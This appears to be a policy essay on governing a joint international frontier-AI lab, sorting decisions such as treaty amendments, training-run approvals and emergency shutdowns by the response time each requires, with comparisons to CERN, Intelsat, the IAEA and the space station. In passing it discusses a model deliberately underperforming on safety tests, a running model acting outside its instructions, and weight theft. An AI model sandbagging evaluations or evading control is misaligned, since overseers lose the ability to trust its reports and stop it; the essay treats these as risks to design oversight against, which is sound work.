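# Classifying the decisions of a joint international AI lab by the response time each requires

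## What a joint international AI lab would have to decide

A joint international AI lab (joint lab) is a laboratory that develops frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at the time, under the oversight of several governments. Private companies, most of them American, now build these models. Researchers and a few politicians have proposed that governments build them together, for reasons ranging from averting a catastrophe to keeping Europe in the industry. No such lab is running yet. If one were, its members would have to agree on a charter, buy computers, approve models and, in an emergency, shut one down. The time available for these decisions varies widely. A decision's required response time runs from when the lab needs the decision to when making it would no longer achieve most of its purpose. Negotiating a treaty can take years, while an order to halt a model that is breaking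 into someone else's computers must come within hours, perhaps less.

### Three families of proposal

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most restrictive design, a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the work humans can do.) Member countries would forbid everyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, and would make cloud-computing companies enforce the ban. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. The facility would have no internet connection and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would start with models no stronger than existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving that the first models are safe. If it could not do so,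 it would stop and wait.

Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the major question of whether governments would ever agree to their proposal. They concede that computation may become a poor proxy for a model's abilities, and they propose lowering the computation limit over time in response. Someone would therefore have to revise the limit repeatedly.

The second design is a commercial consortium. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, models it on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. A private American company, COMSAT, managed Intelsat's system and contracted out the engineering. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the first satellite went up in 1965 and the network covered every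 continent by 1969. In "Intelsat for AGI", nine founding countries would invest and earn returns, with the United States holding 52% of the equity, and the project would hire one or more existing AI companies to build the AI. Members would need the project's approval to train their own models above 10²⁷ FLOP. That limit is a thousand times the one proposed in MAGIC less than three years earlier, and the draft treaty lets the organisation change it. Forethought calls the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

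Europe has its own version, the "CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory that twelve European countries set up by a binding convention after the Second World War. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* contrasts that history with the Commission's more modest AI initiatives. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has promised to pool European AI resources in a similar way. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over three years in *CERN for AI*. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) then designed the institution in detail in *Building CERN for AI*. Their lab would work on trustworthy general-purpose AI alongside the companies, without a monopoly. Its members would be the EU and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

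People use the label "CERN for AI" loosely. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the competing descriptions into five concepts and uses Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool, to judge what each might be worth. In the discussion beneath the online essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, the essayist cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects under the label. The count is second-hand, and the essayist drafted that reply with an AI model. The label can refer to a public rival to the commercial labs, an institute that tests other people's models, a way to secure computing power for Europe, or a joint project to build frontier models. Only a body that builds models faces the decisions below. An inspectorate has a different and shorter list, and *International Institutions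 for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) likewise separates developing frontier AI from setting standards and monitoring compliance.

The essay objects that the politically realistic version of a joint lab, a new European lab trying to catch up, would trail the leaders by two or three generations and do little for safety, because the bottleneck is enforcement. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues against the CERN and Intelsat models on practical grounds, especially if AGI arrives soon. Forethought itself lists bureaucracy, and falling behind competitors because of it, among the disadvantages of an international project compared with an American one. So whether a joint lab is a good idea depends partly on how quickly it could make decisions.

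### Whether any government has proposed one

Seven European countries have come close to creating a joint AI lab. On 2 December 2026, France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which the Élysée announced in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states are preparing a public consortium that would pool their computing capacity and own a non-profit laboratory, which would recruit researchers and pick projects. The first phase is expected to bring in more than €1 billion, of which private partners have pledged about €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the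 expected start.

EFAI would be jointly owned but probably too small to count as a joint lab. The seven states are considering a contribution of 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation), equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. Juijn and colleagues had already described a cluster of 100,000 chips at a single American company, xAI, and their cost estimate is about thirty times EFAI's opening sum. EFAI's research programme also differs from current frontier work. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* describes work on models of the physical world and new learning methods that go beyond today's large language models, the kind behind chatbots. EFAI is the closest thing to a government proposal for a joint lab, but it has launched with much undecided, including the terms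 on which it will publish its models and how the states will divide the computing hours.

Other governments have asked for supervision. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported a statement of 21 September by 22 leaders who want UN members to explore an institution that would set standards and enable verification but would not build AI. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, are not members of EFAI and did not sign the statement.

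### How developers make a frontier model

Developing a frontier model starts with buying compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used for the calculations. Developers need more of it each time. According to Juijn and colleagues, the largest training run of 2023 used about 10 billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010. A joint lab would have to decide how much compute to buy, from whom, and in which countries to put it. Forethought would place half of the compute in the United States.

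The next step is the training run, which often lasts weeks or months. During the run, chips adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model does well at its task. Somebody must approve the run, including its size, data and aim, before it starts. Engineers test the model during training, and if it has abilities that nobody planned for, the lab must decide whether to continue, pause or abandon the run. Hausenloy and colleagues would require constant oversight during training and a method ready for aborting it.

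Developers next train the model further to behave as they want, often following a written description of its proper conduct, called a "model spec". Choosing what goes into that document is as much a political decision as a technical one. Forethought recommends that members rule out, for instance, a model that is loyal to one country or one person.

Evaluators continue to test whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The lab must decide whether the results are good enough and which safeguards to add. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest setting thresholds in advance, so that the lab automatically adds monitoring or tightens security if a model passes a certain level in synthetic biology.

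The lab would deploy a model in two steps. In internal deployment, the lab's own staff use the model, and may have it write code and help develop its successor. This step attracts less attention than a public launch, but it needs its own decision because a model can cause harm even when only staff use it. In external deployment, outsiders use the model, usually over the internet, while the weights stay on the lab's machines. This lets the lab watch for misuse and restrict or withdraw the model later.

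If the lab publishes the weights, it gives up this control. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the lab cannot recall the copies by a later vote.

### Council, technical board and executive

The proposals and the organisations they borrow from mostly divide authority among three bodies. Member governments vote in a council. A standing technical board of experts can approve or refuse the lab's technical steps. The executive, made up of the director-general and staff, runs the lab from day to day.

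Petropoulos and colleagues come closest to the full set. Their council is a Member Representative Board of political appointees, which hires and fires the executive director and receives a report every quarter. Two expert boards work alongside it, one overseeing the lab's mission and the other advising on scaling up and deploying models. Neither is a technical board in the sense just given, because they audit and recommend while governments keep final approval of the big steps. The executive has full autonomy over daily business, a division of authority taken from the European Space Agency. Petropoulos and colleagues worry about political interference, but also about the opposite failure, in which auditors check every small expense and nobody can explain why a large programme began.

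In Forethought's version, countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on a board of governors, and a contracted company would do most of the executive's work. The only expert body in its draft treaty is a committee that would decide, if necessary, whether AGI has arrived.

### The list

Here are twenty-two decisions that a joint lab would face, in no order.

1. Admit a new member country, or turn one away.
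2. Order the next generation of chips.
3. Approve the start of a training run.
4. Replace the executive director.
5. Suspend an employee's access to the weights after suspicious behaviour.
6. Rewrite part of the model spec.
7. Choose the company that will do the development work.
8. Abandon a run after an alarming test result.
9. Amend the founding treaty.
10. Let staff use a new model for AI research.
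11. Set the annual budget and each member's contribution.
12. Open a model to outside users.
13. Publish a model's weights, or give a copy to a member government.
14. Declare that an outside country has broken the rules and should lose its benefits.
15. Move the compute limit above which members may not train models of their own.
16. Warn member governments of a break-in.
17. Divide computing time among research programmes.
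18. Adopt the safety framework, with its tests and thresholds.
19. Block a trick that users have found for getting round a model's safeguards.
20. License the lab's inventions to a private company.
21. Withdraw a model that customers already rely on.
22. Cut off a running model that has begun to act outside its instructions.

Many of these decisions come from Forethought's note, which names nine "major decisions" that would need a two-thirds majority. Others come from the European blueprint, MAGIC and the questions EFAI has left open. The urgent ones, such as 5, 16, 19 and 22, come mostly from the way developers make and run models, because the proposals contain little about them. Forethought's nine do not include stopping a run or a model. The plan does give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres, but their stated purpose is to guard against an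 American takeover of the project. Perhaps the "responsible scaling policy" that the draft treaty calls for would also cover a model that misbehaves, but the treaty text leaves that to a later vote.

If the council took every decision on the list and met twice a year, in June and December, a question that came up at a random moment would wait three months on average for the next meeting, and six at worst. That delay would hardly matter for the treaty amendment. But a training run that started in July and produced an alarming test result in August could be over by October, two months before the ministers met to discuss whether to abandon it, and the lab might already be using the model internally by then. Quarterly meetings would halve the wait, but the council would still act too late on a break-in or a runaway model.

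The obvious remedy is to delegate, and all the detailed proposals do. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as an advantage: other countries get real influence over a small number of decisions, and the United States runs the project day to day. Petropoulos and colleagues separate high-stakes strategy from daily operations. Both proposals sort decisions by importance and assume that whatever is left to the executive is minor. But equally important decisions can differ in urgency. Publishing the weights of a powerful model (decision 13) and cutting off a model that is out of control (decision 22) are both about as important as anything on the list, but publication can wait for a council meeting with little harm, while the cutoff has to happen before ministers could meet.

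## How to work out the response time a decision requires

Anyone sorting a list of decisions by urgency has to estimate a response time for each one, as a number or at least a range, and show how they got it so that others can dispute it. A workable method takes the decisions one at a time, in four steps.

### Four steps

Suppose an employee is secretly copying a model's weights to a server outside the lab. The weights fill 2 terabytes and are being copied at 23 megabytes a second. The lab can stop the copying by suspending the employee's access (decision 5 on the list).

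1. **Name the event that starts the clock.** Here it is the moment the copying begins. It is tempting to start from the alarm, or from the first report to a manager, but the weights are leaving from the first minute. A clock that starts with the alarm hides however long the alarm took.
2. **Find when acting loses most of its value.** At that speed the copy takes about 24 hours. Part of a set of weights is worth far less to a thief than the whole, so suspending access achieves most of its purpose until near the end and almost nothing afterwards. The required response time is 24 hours. Harm often builds up more gradually. If a trick for getting round a model's safeguards would do equal damage on each of ten days, a block on day five prevents only half of it, and the required response time is about five days.
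3. **State the default.** If nobody decides, the copying goes on and the thief gets everything. The lab could choose a different default by having the alarm suspend access automatically until a manager restores it. A missed deadline would then cost an employee some working hours.
4. **Subtract the time to notice, to escalate and to carry out.** What remains is the time people have to deliberate.

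As a formula:

time to deliberate = required response time − (time to notice + time to escalate + time to carry out)

If the lab needs 6 hours to notice the copying, 2 to reach somebody with authority and 1 to cut the access, it has 24 − (6 + 2 + 1) = 15 hours left to decide. That is enough for the executive, and perhaps for a technical board that meets by telephone, but not for a council of ministers from a dozen countries.

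Now suppose noticing takes 30 hours, which is less than some real incidents have taken. The thief has had the full copy for six hours before anyone knows, and the formula gives minus 9 hours. Unanimity, a simple majority and one person with a switch would all be too late, so the lab should focus on detection. It could also lengthen the required response time by limiting outgoing traffic to half the speed. The copy would then take 48 hours, and the lab would have its 15 hours again even with the slow detection.

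Escalation can be slow, but organisations can shorten it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a design for a project run by the US government alone, cites CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president that dates from 1959. In its first year, it cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In the example of the stolen weights, escalation that took nine and a half hours would leave seven and a half to deliberate, while escalation that took one hour would leave sixteen. The gain comes from message routing and practice, and doesn't require any government to give up a vote.

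### Starting and stopping the same activity

Starting a training run requires a decision, and halting it may require another. An inventory should list the two separately, because they require different response times even when the same people make both.

Suppose a lab's approval procedure takes 45 days and its training runs take 90. When researchers apply to begin a run, the chips sit idle or do other work for 45 days, and the run cannot cause harm because it has not started. If a test on day 30 of the run then finds an alarming ability, the same procedure does not produce a decision until day 75, when 15 days of training remain, and the run continues by default in the meantime. The same delay that makes the lab cautious about starting a run therefore increases the risk of harm when a run may need to be stopped.

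Hastings-Woodhouse builds this asymmetry into her design. Before a run begins, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. A board must approve it by a supermajority. The same applies at later checkpoints, such as before staff use the model or before it gains access to new systems. To stop a run, any worried member of the technical staff needs to go through only one designated person. A written justification follows within the hour, and if the threat looks credible, the question goes to the board a few hours later. Longer pauses need endorsement from more senior people. Restarting the run requires another supermajority vote.

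Letting anyone stop a run creates a risk of sabotage, or of a needless stop by a nervous junior engineer. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker rule, under which staff could only request a pause and a review team would answer quickly, but she thinks the safest policy is to let anyone stop the run. Requiring senior endorsement after an hour limits the harm from a bad-faith stop. She also observes that pausing a run is technically simple and that the delay comes from getting permission.

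Delaying the start of new work also has drawbacks. Under the MAGIC proposal, nobody else may train a frontier model, so a slow approval delays the whole field equally. The European lab that Petropoulos and colleagues describe would work alongside commercial companies, which would carry on while its board deliberated. If a lab of this kind exists to make AI safer, a delay in starting its safety research could be harmful. Starting something new can also be the way to stop a harm. For example, if people are using a trick to get around a model's safeguards, the misuse continues until somebody approves a block. Classifying any decision therefore means asking what will keep happening if nobody decides.

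Since the default matters so much, the charter's drafters should choose it deliberately. They could let permission for a training run expire every 30 days unless the technical board renews it. If the board did not act, the run would end, so delay would favour caution during a run as well as at its start. The drawback is that the board would have to renew permission every month, and it may stop reading the files if renewal becomes routine. For harmless requests, drafters can set the opposite default, so that a request goes through unless somebody objects.

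### Reversibility, and when a slower body is worth the wait

Urgency is one reason to give a decision to a small, fast body, and the usual reason to give it to a larger, slower one is that it will make fewer mistakes. How much harm a mistake does depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. A lab that halts a training run by mistake loses some days and can resume from a saved copy of the weights, but a lab that publishes the weights by mistake cannot get them back. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for lower-risk decisions that the board can reverse, such as adopting a new test, and supermajorities for consequential ones that it may not be able to reverse, such as letting staff use a newly trained model.

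A simple model puts speed and quality on one scale. The expected cost of giving a decision to some body is

(chance of error × cost of an error) + (days taken × cost of each day's delay)

Suppose a technical board errs 10% of the time and takes 2 days to decide, while a council errs 4% of the time and takes 45 days. An error does 1,000 units of harm, where a unit might be a million euros or some other measure. If each day of delay does *d* units of harm, the expected harm is 100 + 2*d* for the board and 40 + 45*d* for the council.

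| Cost of one day's delay | Board | Council |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 102 | 85 |
| 1.4 | 102.8 | 103 |
| 5 | 110 | 265 |

The council and the board do equally well when the 60 units the council saves on errors equal the cost of its 43 extra days, which means a delay cost of 60 ÷ 43, or about 1.4 units a day. Above that, the board is better. In general, the break-even daily cost of delay is the difference in error rates times the cost of an error, divided by the difference in days. If an error costs ten times as much, the break-even point rises to about 14 units a day, which is why irreversible decisions can justify a long wait.

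Nobody at a joint lab could state these harms exactly, but a rough estimate is enough to apply the threshold. The council is worth waiting for if 43 days of delay would do less than 6% of the damage of a wrong decision. That is probably true for publishing weights, but certainly false for a decision about a model that is attacking outside computers.

How reversible a decision is also depends on how quickly the body responsible can reverse it. Suppose a wrong decision to let staff use a model does 20 units of harm a day until it is withdrawn. The mistake takes ten days to discover, and each body then needs as long to reverse the decision as it took to make it. The board's mistake lasts 12 days and does 240 units of harm. The mistake of the council, which meets twice a year, lasts 55 days and does 1,100. Multiplying by their error rates of 10% and 4% gives an expected harm of 24 units for the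 board and 44 for the council. The board is therefore the better choice even if taking longer to make the original decision does no harm.

The model should come after the four steps and cannot replace them. In the model, each day of delay does the same harm, but in the theft example the thief has all the weights after 24 hours. A body that cannot act within the required response time is ruled out, whatever its error rate. In the theft example, that excludes both the council and a board that takes two days.

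The model also leaves out legitimacy. Governments may obey a council's ruling that they would ignore from a panel of experts, and a member that thinks the board has overstepped could withdraw its money or its chips. Even a correct decision achieves little if members refuse to carry it out. Legitimacy favours the council more as the stakes rise, but it is hard to quantify.

The error rates are also a weak point. A single rate combines wrong approvals and wrong refusals, which may do very different amounts of harm. A supermajority rule reduces wrong approvals partly by increasing wrong refusals. The rates also depend on time and workload, so a council that has to answer in two days would not maintain its 4% error rate.

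If the board and the council both had to approve a risky step, their errors would be correlated, because both would read the same test reports. A bad step would get through only if both were wrong, which would happen 0.4% of the time (10% of 4%) if their mistakes were independent. But a model may underperform on purpose in its tests, as Hastings-Woodhouse warns, and the resulting report would mislead everyone who relied on it. If misleading reports occur 3% of the time and account for that much of each body's error rate, both are wrong together about 3% of the time. The second approval then adds weeks and removes far fewer errors than the 0.4% figure implies. Paying for an independent set of tests would probably prevent more errors.

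### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Setting a deadline by how quickly harm could occur is established practice in nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with civilian nuclear programmes do not divert material to weapons. To set its deadlines, it starts from the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its *Safeguards Glossary* gives estimates for each type of material, and the 2001 edition also gives target times for detecting that a large amount has gone missing.

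| Material | Conversion time | Target for detection (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides and other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The targets set the frequency of inspections. They apply to "abrupt" diversion, in which a country takes a "significant quantity" (8 kilograms for plutonium) at once. The agency's general inspection criteria assume that any country might have the means of conversion. The conversion times also assume that the necessary plants exist, that the country has tested its processes, and that every other part of the bomb is ready. These worst-case assumptions let the agency set a deadline without judging a particular government's intentions. The IAEA's 2001 rules allowed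 longer targets where the agency had concluded that a country had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

The two columns match only loosely in the most dangerous row. A country that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the parts in 7 to 10 days and have them for almost three weeks before the next inspection. The conversion time leaves out moving the material and assembling the bomb, so the real gap is somewhat smaller. Presumably weekly inspections would have been too expensive or too intrusive for the countries concerned. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2017), a think tank, adds that in practice the agency cares more about accounting for the full quantity of material over the year than about meeting the timeliness goals. The agency has an explicit method and still settles for practical targets. A joint lab would be under the same pressure,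 so its inventory should record the required response time separately from the target the lab adopts.

The nuclear targets also cover only the first subtraction in the formula, the time taken to notice. If noticing takes as long as the conversion, no time is left to escalate, deliberate or act. The agency "does not have the authority to take action directly" (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Its inspectors report to its board of governors, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. These later stages can take years. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and the agreement that limited it came in 2015, after rounds of sanctions and negotiation. The inspection targets for declared material do not apply to a hidden programme, but the case went through the same chain of bodies. Such delays matter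 less if early detection mainly deters countries from trying, but a misbehaving model may not be deterred at all.

A joint lab should also copy how the inspectors handle uncertainty in detection. For checks that rely on accounting for material, the agency chooses in advance the probability that it will catch a diversion, 90% where it wants high assurance and 20% where it accepts low. It usually holds the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less. The lab's inventory should likewise attach a detection probability to an entry such as "six hours to notice". If the monitoring catches a theft within six hours nine times out of ten, then one time in ten the lab will have less than the planned fifteen hours to deliberate, or no time at all.

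### How the space station's partners divided their planning

The International Space Station resembles a joint lab more closely, since several governments own it together and have to run it continuously. The American and European space agencies' memorandum of understanding, *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (NASA and ESA, 1998), divides operations into strategic, tactical and execution levels.

The strategic level of the International Space Station consists of a coordination board and the panels beneath it. The American, European, Canadian, Japanese and Russian agencies each have one representative on the board. The partners submit plans for using the station five years ahead, and the board approves a combined plan every year. At the tactical level, a joint organisation led by NASA turns that plan into cargo lists and crew assignments, and fixes the requirements for each period of operations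 two years before it begins. At the execution level, the control centres in Houston and Moscow run the station in real time. The flight director in Houston must approve changes to the day's timeline and, according to NASA's description of how the centres work together, has final authority.

These levels are planning horizons and do not map exactly onto response classes. A strategic question can become urgent, for instance if a partner's rocket fails. The coordination board works by consensus, but the memorandum allows its chairman, who comes from NASA, to decide if the board cannot reach consensus "within the time required". Plans that stay within a partner's allocation and do not conflict with anyone else's are approved automatically. The panels are supposed to settle operational questions themselves and send up only those on which they cannot agree.

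The chairman's power has limits that a joint lab's members would probably also insist on. It does not cover mainly political matters, which go to consultation between the partners. A partner that disputes a decision can decline to carry it out on its own part of the station until the consultation ends. This works for a structure made of separate modules, but no partner has its own separate part of a training run, and a government that hosts some of the chips could stop the whole run.

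The chairman must also be someone the other members will accept. On the International Space Station, NASA had the right to 76.6% of the power, crew time and other resources that the American, European, Japanese and Canadian partners shared for research, and Europe had 8.3%. In Forethought's plan the United States would own 52% of the project, which might be enough for the others to accept an American chairman. A lab of seven European states with comparable shares would have no obvious candidate, and would do better to give the chair to an office than to a country.

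### Whether anyone can know the urgency in advance

A critic could accept all the arithmetic but object that its most important number is a guess, because nobody knows how long a lab would have between a model acquiring a dangerous ability and the harm becoming permanent. Hastings-Woodhouse says the time available is actively debated. She considers it speculative, but not thoroughly refuted, that an AI could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. If the estimates range from minutes to months, sorting decisions into classes may only hide how little is known.

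The method needs only an order-of-magnitude estimate of the response time. For example, whether a council has four months or seven to amend a model spec does not change who should amend it. Where the estimated range crosses several classes, the drafters can plan for the short end, as the nuclear inspectors did. For a stop decision, planning for hours when there were weeks causes a brief and perhaps unnecessary pause, while planning for weeks when there were hours allows whatever the stop was meant to prevent. But planning every decision for the worst case would move nearly all of them to the executive, since only the executive can act in hours. The short end should therefore govern only stops, which a higher body can review afterwards, while decisions to start something can wait.

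The space station's planners also prepared for surprises without predicting them. NASA's *International Space Station Program Off-Nominal Situation Plan* (2000) covers unplanned events that disrupt operations or threaten the crew. It sorts them into four kinds: disruptions to assembly, disruptions to supply flights, the loss of a critical system, and emergencies such as fire. The partners work out responses in three stages, beginning more than 18 months before a launch, when there is still time to order hardware, and ending with detailed procedures and crew training for the particular mission. They generally check the options beforehand and choose between them when the event happens, so most of the deliberation is done before the emergency, when there is more time. NASA had done something similar for the Apollo flights, for which managers, crews and contractors agreed in advance on the criteria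 for aborting a mission.

This kind of preparation is slow, though. In the plan's first edition, the chapters on failed systems and on fire, loss of pressure and toxic leaks contained only introductions. Separate documents covered the crew's actions in a fire or a loss of pressure, but the partners had finished their joint plan for slower events first. A joint lab could easily do the same, because treaty negotiators will spend years writing about membership and budgets before anyone writes down who may switch off a model outside working hours.

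For an emergency that nobody has foreseen, the space station partners agreed on who decides rather than predicting how quickly a decision would be needed. They consult one another, and if there is no time for that, or if they cannot agree in time, NASA and ESA leave the decision to NASA, which must follow procedures settled beforehand for carrying it out. Article 10 of their memorandum doesn't specify a number of hours, so whoever is in charge has to judge at the time whether consultation is possible. A joint lab needs a similar fallback rule for events that fit none of the entries in its classification.

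The objection still has some force. The nuclear estimates rest on chemistry and metalworking, and the agency printed the same conversion times in 2022 as in 2001. Estimates about AI models would become obsolete much sooner, so each should carry a date, and the lab should redo them for every new generation of models. If the true figure for some danger is minutes, the time to deliberate is negative under any arrangement that involves a person. The lab can then only install automatic cutoffs or refuse to begin the run. It has weeks to decide whether to begin, so if it doubts that it could stop in time, it should demand more evidence before approving the run. Hastings-Woodhouse suspects that for very advanced models this evidence may not exist by the time a lab is able to train them, and she concludes that a project keeping to its own standards would probably have to pause.

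## Charter, membership and voting rules, decided over years

Decisions about the lab itself allow the most time to respond. They cover who belongs to it, how many votes each member has, where it is, who owns what it makes, and how any of this can change. Governments normally settle such matters in a treaty, which usually binds each government only after it has ratified the text, often by a vote in parliament. The four steps give these rough estimates for a lab that trains a new generation of models about once a year.

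| Decision | What starts the clock | Default | Required response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the lab by treaty | Governments want a say in frontier AI | Companies go on building it without them | 1–3 years, less if AI advances quickly |
| Admit a member | A country applies | It stays outside and may back a rival | 6–12 months |
| Suspend a member | A serious breach | It keeps its votes and its access | Days for access, months for votes |
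| Expel a member | The breach continues after suspension | It stays on, suspended | About a year |
| Settle a withdrawal | A member gives notice | It leaves on the treaty's standard terms | The notice period |
| Reset voting shares | Contributions drift away from votes | The old shares stand | 1–3 years |
| Amend the treaty | A clause stops working | The old clause still binds everyone | 1–3 years for a well-chosen clause |
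| Choose the location | Members agree to build | Nobody can start building | 6–12 months |
| Decide who owns the results | The lab drafts its first development contract | The contractor's terms apply | Before anyone signs the contract |
| Appoint a director-general | A term nears its end, or the post falls vacant | Nobody is in charge | A year, or days for a stand-in |

Two of these decisions can become urgent, suspending a member and replacing a director-general who leaves suddenly. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) lets the council leave the post vacant for a time and appoint an acting director-general with whatever powers it chooses. At ITER, the experimental fusion reactor being built by seven members, the council must appoint a director-general unanimously, so a single member could keep the post empty. A joint lab should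 name a stand-in in advance, because a council that meets twice a year cannot choose one within days.

The members should also agree on ownership before they hire a company to build the models, as Forethought proposes. Its draft treaty gives the organisation all the intellectual property, including the models. At ITER, each member can keep the rights to what its own agencies and contractors invent, but must license the inventions free of charge to the other members for publicly funded fusion research. That suits ITER because its members contribute separate components to the reactor. A model's weights can't be divided into national contributions, so a joint lab's models probably need a single owner.

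### Joining, leaving and expulsion

CERN and ITER admit new members only by unanimous vote. Existing members must hear of an application at least three months before CERN's council discusses it, or six months before ITER's council decides on it. Intelsat's interim agreement (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966) let any member of the International Telecommunication Union join on financial terms set by Intelsat's governing committee, but protected the founders' influence by capping the newcomers' combined voting shares at 17%. Forethought's draft treaty would admit any country willing to invest and obey the rules unless a supermajority voted to keep it out. That would make the project easier to join, but it could also let in countries with poor security.

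Members of CERN could not give notice to leave during the convention's first seven years. At ITER the wait is ten years, and the host may not leave at all. In both organisations, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice, so leaving takes one to two years. Intelsat's interim agreement required only three months' notice. With such short notice, a member of a joint lab could stay just long enough to learn how the models work, then leave to build its own. But long notice would let a departing government go on reading test results for up to two years. The charter could avoid both problems by holding members to their payments throughout the notice period and ending their access to weights and files on the day they give notice.

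Existing rules on expulsion mostly deal with members that do not pay. Intelsat could suspend such a member's rights, wait at least three months, and then treat its government as having withdrawn. At CERN, a country that owes more than its contributions for the current year and the previous one loses its vote automatically, unless two-thirds of the members restore it. CERN can also expel a member that fails to meet its obligations, by a vote of two-thirds of all members, but its council is required to meet only once a year.

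These procedures would be too slow to stop a member whose seconded staff were copying model weights. The executive should be able to suspend those staff's access immediately, but the suspension should lapse unless the council confirms it within, say, 30 days. The council could then take a year to decide whether to expel the member. However, it could hardly expel a country that hosts half the chips, as the United States would in Forethought's plan.

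### How long founding has taken

CERN took nearly five years to go from the first public proposal to a treaty in force. Seifert's informal essay on its origins begins in December 1949, when a French official read out a proposal by the physicist Louis de Broglie at a conference in Lausanne. Six months later, the American physicist Isidor Rabi took the idea to UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. In February 1952, governments opened for signature an agreement that created a provisional council to plan the laboratory. The convention followed in July 1953 and came into force in September 1954.

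ITER took almost 22 years to set up. According to ITER's *History*, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the project to Ronald Reagan in November 1985, and the members approved a final design in 2001. Much of the time went on engineering, but the delay in choosing a site was purely political. In December 2003, ministers from the six members of the time met near Washington to choose between a French site and a Japanese one. They split evenly and took 18 months to agree, according to ITER's history of the site decision. The deadlock eased after the EU suggested building the reactor with only China and Russia, and after the members had begun to plan other fusion facilities that could compensate the loser. A G8 summit in July 2005 gave them a deadline, and they agreed about a week before it.

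The space station's present treaty dates from 29 January 1998, about four years after the existing partners invited Russia to join. It came into force on 27 March 2001, when the first modules were already in orbit and a crew was living on board.

| Treaty | First proposal or talks | Signature | In force | Months to signature | Months from signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Dec 1949 | July 1953 | Sept 1954 | 43 | 15 |
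| Intelsat, interim | Aug 1962 | Aug 1964 | Aug 1964 | 24 | 0 |
| Intelsat, definitive | Feb 1969 | Aug 1971 | Feb 1973 | 30 | 18 |
| ITER | Nov 1985 | Nov 2006 | Oct 2007 | 252 | 11 |
| Space station | Dec 1993 | Jan 1998 | Mar 2001 | 50 | 38 |

Negotiation took longer than ratification in every case. The starting dates are not quite comparable, since a speech in Lausanne is a less definite start than a formal conference, but CERN's negotiation was still longer than its ratification if counted from the agreement of February 1952.

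How long ratification takes depends partly on how many governments must ratify. ITER's treaty needed all seven, and CORDIS's *ITER agreement activated* reports that China was the last, so the treaty could not take effect until China had ratified. CERN needed ratification by seven countries that together would pay at least 75% of the budget, and Switzerland, the host, had to be one of them. Intelsat's definitive agreement needed only two-thirds of the existing members, holding two-thirds of the shares. It came into force four to five months before Italy and West Germany ratified, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

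Suppose that seven governments each have an independent 90% chance of ratifying within a year. The chance that all seven ratify in that time is only 48%, but the chance that at least five do is 97%. A joint lab that needed only five ratifications would therefore start sooner, though possibly without a member that hosts its chips or pays for most of them. CERN dealt with that risk by also naming the indispensable country in its threshold, and a joint lab could easily do the same.

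### Why Intelsat began quickly

Intelsat's interim agreement came into force on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature, because it needed only two governments to sign without reserving the right to seek approval at home. A government that did need approval could become a full party by declaring that it would apply the agreement provisionally. A signatory that had neither approved the agreement nor made this declaration within nine months lost its place, and the others took over its share.

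Politics also helped, because the United States wanted a quick victory in the space race and preferred to negotiate with a small group. Its partners had little to bargain with. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but then realised that their technology was not good enough. COMSAT had already ordered the first satellite.

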